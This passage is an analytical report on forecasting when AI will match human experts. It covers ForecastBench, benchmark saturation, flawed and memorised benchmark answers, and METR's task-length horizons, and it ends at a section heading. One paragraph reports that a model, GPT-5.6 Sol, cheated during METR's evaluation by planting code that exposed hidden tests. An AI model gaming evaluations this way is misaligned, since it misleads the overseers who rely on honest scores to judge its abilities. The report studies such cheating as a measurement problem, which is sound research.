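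Wei and colleagues think existing human baselines can't support firm comparisons between people and AI, and they published a checklist for researchers who report such baselines. The lab's collection illustrates why one is needed, since it mixes thousands of crowd workers with handfuls of specialists, under different time limits and with different pay and access to tools.

The most useful new data for forecasting would come from giving the same people both easy and hard tests. If a few dozen accountants or chemists took both the puzzles and the science exams, their scores would show where ordinary experts stand on each ability, which the lab currently has to assume.

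### ForecastBench, where the projected date has nearly arrived

Most of these projections can't be checked yet. ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, is an exception. It asks people and AI systems for the probability of future events, so nobody can look up the answers and no model can have seen them in training.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* uses superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, as its human baseline. They are among the best in their field, so they are harder to match than ordinary experts. The institute also tested members of the public, whose median forecast fell from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd within a year as AI models passed it.

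ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and a person who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. AI scores were falling by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line gives late 2026 as the date when AI would match the superforecasters, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

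A later update, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, moved the central date to November 2026 and the interval to January 2026–November 2027. It also projected parity in June 2026 on "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources like stock prices and economic statistics, and in August 2026 on "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms. The overall date is later than both, probably because different models were ahead on each kind of question, while overall parity needs one system that is good at both.

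In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. A system from Cassi AI now ranked above them on market questions. The overall accuracy of that system, and of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

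So the forecast date held and was, if anything, a few months too late. However, "statistically indistinguishable" means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The evidence is better for Cassi AI's system (p = 0.41) than for the other entries (p = 0.14 to 0.16), whose results more clearly favour the superforecasters. Cassi AI's entry is also a specialised system that searches for information and combines several models, whereas the institute's examples of past progress were individual models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4.20. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top humans by the end of the year. If the forecast is taken to require a general-purpose model, "late 2026" still looks about right.

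The projection was also fairly easy, because the remaining gap was about a year of progress on a measure that had been improving steadily. Its success is some reason to trust a straight-line projection over one year, but much less reason to trust the lab's projection to the level of top performers, which spans two or more years.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has reached parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but several of its points are sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although teams usually do better than individuals. The latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute itself says the adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new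 round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. On market questions, forecasters see the current price, which is already a good forecast. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked this for the whole leaderboard of 11 August 2026. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it reliably.

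Cassi AI's system is about as good as the human baseline on these questions, but a program that repeated the market price would be hard to tell apart from either. Equal performance on market questions is therefore weak evidence that AI can match superforecasters on questions without a market.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate competition that avoids the problem of an old baseline because its professional forecasters compete again each season. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer, far too little to distinguish from chance. This is the best reason to think the ForecastBench result is not just a product of outdated human scores. However, four of the ten professionals still beat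 every individual AI system.

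## What a saturated benchmark does to a forecast

A benchmark is saturated when the leading AI models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Krakauer uses the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time to measure how well a test separates them. As that spread shrinks towards zero, the differences between scores become mostly noise, and a trend line through the scores no longer shows how fast AI is improving.

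A benchmark can saturate above, near or below the human level, so saturation is separate from parity with people. GPQA Diamond has saturated well above its human baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists six models released in 2026 with scores between 92.6% and 96.0%, while the experts OpenAI recruited scored 70%. The first set of ARC-AGI puzzles has saturated at about the human level. ARC Prize's *Results* has ten entries at exactly 98.5% by November 2026, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. A test could also saturate below the human baseline if, for example, every model got the same low score because it lacked a necessary tool.

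AI can also reach parity long before a test saturates. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series. A model with that score would match the average tester but still be 52 points below the maximum.

### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn largely from AI developers' own reports. For each one, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best model and divided it by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. If R is the result, then:

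**saturation index = e^(−R²)**

An index near 1 means the gap between the leading models is too small to distinguish from noise, and an index near 0 means the test still separates them. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. With a standard error of 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

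Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. Among tests less than two years old, 43% had saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference alone is not statistically significant, but when the researchers analysed all the factors together, a test's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently.

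Several popular defences against saturation made no clear difference. Tests with private questions saturated about as much as public ones, though the sample had only four private tests. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either, nor did avoiding questions built from templates. Multilingual tests looked more durable, but they were also newer. Tests written by experts seemed less saturated than other tests of the same age. One of them was ARC-AGI, but the leading models' scores on it have since moved close together.

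The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers estimated noise. They used the square root of the number of questions so that a few enormous tests would not dominate, which meant treating MATH-500 as if it had about 22 questions. With all 500, its standard error would be 0.7 points and its index 0.14, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full count, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although their order changed little. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the claim that nearly half have saturated. Because the formula includes the number of questions, it also partly produces the finding that larger tests are less likely to saturate.

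The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, gets 0.99 although the top models cluster around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a new kind of model might separate the field again. A forecaster who mistook 79% for the ceiling would be assuming that no such model is coming.

### How a ceiling bends the trend

The S-curve that links ability to score flattens near the top of a test. On ARC-AGI, a ten-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises a model's score by 47 percentage points in the steep middle of the curve, but by only about four when the index goes from 160 to 170. A straight line through the later scores would make progress look more than ten times slower, and would put the date when AI reaches any higher human baseline much too late.

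The obvious remedy is to fit a curve that levels off, such as the logistic:

**score = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (time − midpoint)))**

The ceiling is hard to estimate. In April 2026, Krakauer fitted this kind of curve to the best GPQA Diamond scores and got a ceiling of 92%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 96% in September.

Early scores contain even less information about the ceiling. Suppose that the human baseline on an invented test is 50%, and that the best AI scored 2% at the start and 8% two years later. All four of these curves pass exactly through both scores:

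| Curve | Score after 1 year | Score after 3 years | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, no ceiling | 4.0% | 16.0% | 4.6 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 5.4 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 55% | 4.1% | 14.6% | 7.4 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 40% | 4.1% | 14.1% | Never |

A measurement after one year would be useless for choosing between them. Even after three years, their predictions differ by less than two points, and a score near 15% on a 500-question test has a standard error of 1.6 points. The forecaster would have to use something other than the scores to decide between "in about two years" and "never".

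The general reason is that data from the growth phase contain very little information about the later slowdown (Sandberg, *Sigmoids behaving badly*, 2021). The errors also tend to go one way, because a fitted S-curve levels off as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse (see the review *Forecasting*, 2020). This is a reason to be cautious about *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and projects a plateau soon, while METR's exponential keeps rising. The S-curve fits the past data better, but it also has more adjustable parameters, and a good fit to the past is weak evidence about a ceiling that AI has not yet reached.

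### Wrong answers and remembered answers

Errors in a test can put its real ceiling below 100%. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it found errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records 135 corrections and 12 removals. Scores from before and after a revision that large also don't form a single trend, because they come from different tests.

Even a few flawed questions can change the rankings once models score near the maximum. Stanford AI Lab describes 88 flawed questions, about 5% of the total, in GSM8K, a test of primary-school mathematics. When the lab corrected for them, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-to-last place to second.

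The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. The AI receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Developers used the benchmark widely from August 2024 to track progress in software engineering. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

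The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82. Some hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes.

Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, which would have implied a ceiling of 90–95%. Given the 84% ceiling, the best models had already solved almost all the fair tasks, so the slowdown was no reason to expect slower progress in programming.

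Models can get past such a ceiling if their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning contained information about that option from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, across 15 turns each. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or details of the task text.

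If a model has memorized a benchmark's answers, the forecast date for matching experts will be too early, while flawed questions usually make it too late. The two errors may partly cancel out, but a forecaster can't tell from the score alone which is larger.

### Why replacement tests look hard and then fall quickly

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Sound tasks alone could account for a score of only about 70%, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the hidden tests accepted incomplete fixes.

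Designers of a replacement test choose tasks that current models fail, so the initial gap reflects their choice of tasks at least as much as what AI can't do. Some of those failures come from bad luck or an awkward test setup, and the next model may avoid them without being much more capable. Once models reach the steep part of the S-curve, scores rise very fast. A projection from a test's first few months will usually give a date that is too late.

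ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. It came out in March 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. It puts an AI into simple two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores it on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the test setup.

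In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. The choice of setup affected scores more than the level of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second setup, far above its best result in the first. OpenAI had found in July that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

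TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%, which many people compared, come from different setups. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still remarkable. A forecaster has to use the same setup throughout a trend. For comparisons with people, the setup behind the 99.9% seems fairer, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

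In that setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The players came from a group of about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles, so the result shows parity with ordinary people, not experts. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 98%. The test still separates weaker models, with Grok 4.7 at 10% and Inkling 2 Small at under 3%.

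### GDPx, a test with room at the top

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched at the start of November 2026, is far from saturated. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* describes 206 tasks, which 14 specialist companies helped create, in 11 fields including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

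These scores leave plenty of room to distinguish future models, but they are a poor measure of how far AI is from professional ability. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) discusses the expertise needed to write tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, so low scores were part of the design. The leaderboard ranks only AI models, so a score of 19.3% could be close to an ordinary professional's or very far from it. Safety filters also lower some scores by blocking work in biology and cybersecurity.

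A test can be too hard to measure progress, just as it can be too easy. Almost every model scored zero on the finance and law tasks at launch, so a model could improve a lot at both before its score rose. Kan and colleagues later added a version of the leaderboard that gives partial credit in those fields.

Projections of the overall score are not very reliable, because they rest on less than a month of data and, with 206 tasks, each score is uncertain by two or three points. A straight line through 12% and 19.3% reaches 50% in March 2027, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches it in late January 2027.

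### What a full score is evidence of

A saturated test may show that AI has mastered the skill or only the test. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for mastery. Nine models answered questions from six datasets, each in 24 versions with changes such as new wording or stray characters. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. On an easy test of whether film reviews were positive, the models were right 95–97% of the time and consistent on 81–94% of questions. If they had made errors at random at the same rate, they would have been consistent on only 33–54%. Across all the datasets, accuracy explained 92% of the variation in consistency.

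So high scores don't usually depend on the exact wording of the questions. But the study did not include the leading closed models, and a model that had memorised an answer might well still give it when the question was reworded.

Mathematics provides better evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. OpenAI funded that benchmark and has access to part of it, so the score is somewhat suspect. However, Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240, so Astra can't have memorised the proof.

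The cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that models had learned about the older flaws in training, so it built a version using flaws from June to August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, so the saturated test had hidden some of the progress between the models as well as overstating their ability.

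Either memorisation or harder questions could explain the fall. Researchers can find out which by giving the same human experts both the old and the new questions. If the experts do equally well on both and the AI does much worse on the new ones, its old score came partly from memory. If the experts' scores fall as well, the new questions are probably harder. To check whether the test is too narrow, researchers would also need to test the same models on work from the same occupation that doesn't fit the test's format, such as tasks with unclear goals. ARC Prize gives this kind of narrowness as a reason not to treat Astra's result as proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

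If a model's score holds up on fresh questions, the date it passed the human baseline is sound, even though the test has since saturated. Forecasters have to estimate the speed of further progress with a measure that still has room to rise, such as a harder test, a combined index or the length of tasks AI can finish. However, METR, which tracks task length, has also been running short of tasks long enough for the best models.

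## Projecting the length of tasks that AI can finish

Unlike a test score, a time horizon has no maximum, so forecasters can keep using it as long as somebody supplies longer tasks. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it said it chose task length because AI agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but struggled to string many of them together.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually completes much faster. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's long tasks are single pieces of work, such as debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. One eight-hour example, from *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, is speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor.

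### How METR measures a horizon

METR first pays experienced contractors from the relevant fields to do the tasks and times them. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it records the task as two hours long. If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.

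Like new hires, the contractors start each project unfamiliar with it, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long equivalent work takes a professional in an ordinary job. The contractors' strong education could have the opposite effect if it makes them faster than most people in their occupation.

Next, each AI model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a curve that links the model's success to task length:

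**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)**

The curve gives a 50% chance of success on a task exactly as long as the horizon, and its slope determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A slope of 0.6 roughly reproduces its results, giving it a 70% chance on a three-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour one. Related tasks each count for less in the fit, so a family of 16 has only as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

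The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

**80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1 ÷ slope)**

With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, or 71 minutes for Opus 4.6. Both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) points out that a model can get a lower 80% horizon by doing better on very hard tasks, because the extra successes make the curve shallower.

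METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The same curve would put it at about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6, but that number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. Measuring it properly would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope of the line determines the doubling time.

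### Estimates of the doubling time

The original 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. Progress already seemed to be speeding up. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the test set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. Another update followed in November.

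| METR estimate published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Up to recent models such as GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

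The three January figures come from overlapping data and differ mainly in the starting year. For projecting a year or two ahead, the figure since 2023 seems the best compromise. The long-run figure gives a lot of weight to models like GPT-2, which could do almost nothing on these tasks, and the figure since 2024 depends on only a few models.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR switched to the new set, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. This widened the gap between the two models from four doublings to nearly six. Since they came out 21 months apart, the implied doubling time dropped from about five months to about three and a half.

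METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is just inside it, so the update is compatible with a steady pace since 2023 and is not good evidence of a further acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January release, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of the computing budget. METR's results showed no such slowdown by November 2026, which counts against that prediction.

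### How the old tasks ran out

Most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged. Time Horizon 1.1 added longer ones, but only five of its 228 tasks took more than 16 hours and none took more than 30. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take.

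Claude Opus 4.6 nearly exhausted this supply. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for its time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is about 12 times the bottom, a difference of more than a year of progress at the November pace. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by early March considered that much too low. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

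With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private to keep their solutions out of models' training data. When METR removed the public ones, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven, while most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. METR suspects this is because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, and several of the public tasks are of that kind. On one of them, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.6 always succeeded and Opus 4.5 never did. Leaked answers would also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

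In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, when it tried to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it planted code in its early submissions that exposed the hidden tests. METR (2026) found that the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as successes overstates what the model can do honestly, but counting them as failures may understate it, since some might have succeeded without cheating.

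By September, METR was relying on other evidence. To assess Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments with quality ratings and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Five tasks are enough to examine one model closely but far too few to establish a trend.

### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

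On 20 November 2026, METR published a replacement for its old task set, with tasks far longer than any in the original. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

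In March 2025, METR projected that general-purpose agents would handle a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years. On the kind of task METR tests, AI reached week-long tasks in about a year and a half.

The length of a week-long task is much less certain than that of a one-hour task, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In METR's earlier data, 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so the estimate for any one task could still be off by two doublings. Random errors partly cancel out across many tasks, but if researchers tend to overestimate long tasks more than short ones, the horizon will appear to double faster than it does.

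The new set also includes tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers judged that none of them would be useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are improving at this work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation design "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A design at that level was evidently still not good enough to use. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving at them, so there is no doubling time for judgment to compare with the 3.6 months.

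The difference matters for forecasts about ordinary experts because developers find it much easier to train models on verifiable tasks, whose success a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can immediately check whether code runs or a proof is correct. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where results may take months to appear and experts may disagree about them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much. Advising a client or deciding which problem to tackle is closer to METR's judgment tasks than to its coding tasks, so a doubling time from the coding tasks may be much too short for such work.

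### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. Suppose that the best 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, roughly the most that the old tasks could measure. Reaching 167 hours would take log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, until March 2027, or about 24 months at seven months per doubling, until March 2028.

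The November result provides a partial check. If a working week is 40 hours and GPT-6 Astra had that horizon in September 2026, the horizon grew by 1.3 doublings in six months, or one every four and a half months. That doubling time is longer than 3.6 months but much closer to it than to seven. From 40 hours in September, a working month is 2.1 doublings away, which gives a date of about April 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and about November 2027 if it doubles every seven. The check is rough because the March and September figures come from different sets of tasks.

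These dates are for software engineering and similar tasks with clear instructions, at a 50% success rate. They also assume that growth stays exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible models of growth to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. As with early test scores, choosing between them requires evidence from outside the data.

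### How much the statistics move the dates

METR's curve is sensitive to failures on easy tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The original curve was shallow because it had to fit a few failures on very short tasks, and a shallow curve also predicts more success on very long ones. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

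METR tried other curves and best predicted the tasks held back from the fit when it gave every model the same slope. For recent models, reasonable alternatives raised the 80% horizon by up to 100% and lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Lowering the 50% horizon by 35% delays the date when it reaches a working month by about two months at the fast pace and four at the slow one. The doubling time affects that date much more.

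In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions METR's more basic assumption that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, to results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

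METR's estimates suggest that growth has sped up since models moved past the easy stretch. The best horizon rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every five or six months. It then rose to over five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling in under four months each time. Because these later steps were harder, growth in the models' underlying ability may have sped up by more than the horizons suggest. Fithian found that the relation between human time and AI difficulty was close to a straight line above 30 minutes, but no task took over 30 hours, so the data can't show whether this holds up to a working month.

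The human times also need scrutiny, because METR treats them as exact and counts only successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) is a reanalysis that allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of testers and estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

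A factor of 2.3 in task length equals 1.2 doublings, which moves the projected date for tasks that take a working month by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by one to two and a half months. Both shifts are smaller than the 12 months between the fast and slow projections, so the choice of which period to take the trend from matters more than the exact human times.

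Some of the errors also push the estimates in opposite directions. People who fail a task would presumably have needed longer than those who succeed, so leaving them out makes tasks look too short. Including them raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the tasks with the longest recorded times probably rank there partly because those times are too high. METR's rough correction for this lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Together, the two corrections might roughly cancel out.

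ErnestScribbler asked METR for data to test for a possible bias in the doubling time itself. If the most skilled contractors did the hardest tasks, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert. The newer models that solve these tasks would then get horizons that are too low, and METR's estimate of the doubling time would be too long.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

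METR has compared horizons across several domains and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. It expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for one kind of task is 100 times shorter than the horizon for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind. It would then reach one working month two years later than software if horizons double every 3.6 months, and nearly four years later if they double every seven months.

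A writer for the AI publication Transformer disputes that the similar growth rates across domains are independent evidence of the trend. Many of the human times in other domains are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are often just as artificial as METR's, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. These are good reasons not to count each domain as separate confirmation, but they don't show that the growth rates are wrong. To forecast when AI will match lawyers or accountants, a forecaster would still have to measure how long those professionals take to do their own work.

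In follow-up tests, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A colleague may reject code that passes every test. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons are far shorter on companies' own work than on benchmarks.

### Which horizon equals an everyday expert

Every date above depends on which task length and success rate would make an AI equal to an everyday expert, and forecasters have not settled this. The table shows how long after March 2026 AI would reach each of three task lengths at two success rates. It starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon a tenth as long, which is the ratio for Opus 4.6.

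| Task length | Success rate | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 50% | Already reached | Already reached |
| Working day (8 hours) | 80% | 8 months | 16 months |
| Working week (40 hours) | 50% | 5 months | 9 months |
| Working week (40 hours) | 80% | 17 months | 33 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 50% | 12 months | 24 months |
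| Working month (167 hours) | 80% | 24 months | 47 months |

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% always adds about 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the fast pace and almost two at the slow one. That gap is uncertain because the alternative curves bring the two horizons closer together. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* says the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

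A model that succeeds 50% of the time overall can have very different chances on different tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks close to its horizon of about two hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those. Asking it again would not help with the tasks it always failed, whereas a human expert might complete them with more time.

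People fail long tasks too, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead compares AI with people at each task length. If only a third of skilled people can finish a certain month-long task, an AI that succeeds a third of the time has matched them, even though its 50% horizon is much shorter than a month. The post argues that METR's fixed success rates probably understate how quickly AI is approaching human level in software, and estimates that AI would match people in early 2026, or in late 2026 with a stronger human baseline.

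The horizon in the title, about 840,000 years, shouldn't be taken literally, because when the success rates of AI and people fall at almost the same speed as tasks get longer, the two curves meet at an extremely long task length or not at all, and a slight change in either can move the meeting point by thousands of years. The date is less sensitive to such changes, but it still depends on how often METR's contractors succeeded, who were new to each project. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish more of the long tasks, which would raise the success rate AI has to match and give a later date.

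To choose a row of the table, a forecaster would need to know how often ordinary professionals finish tasks that take a day, a week or a month. Time Horizon 1.1 can't provide those rates because it has measured human times for only five tasks of eight hours or more.

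## Side-by-side comparisons with working professionals

Researchers can also compare AI with professionals directly by giving both the same instructions and files and asking each for a finished piece of work, such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet. Other professionals then judge the results, ideally without knowing which one came from the AI. The judges can choose the better of the two, which shows how the AI compares with a person. They can instead check the AI's work against a list of requirements, but this only shows how often the work is good enough, not whether a professional would have done better.

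### GDPval and its win-or-tie rate

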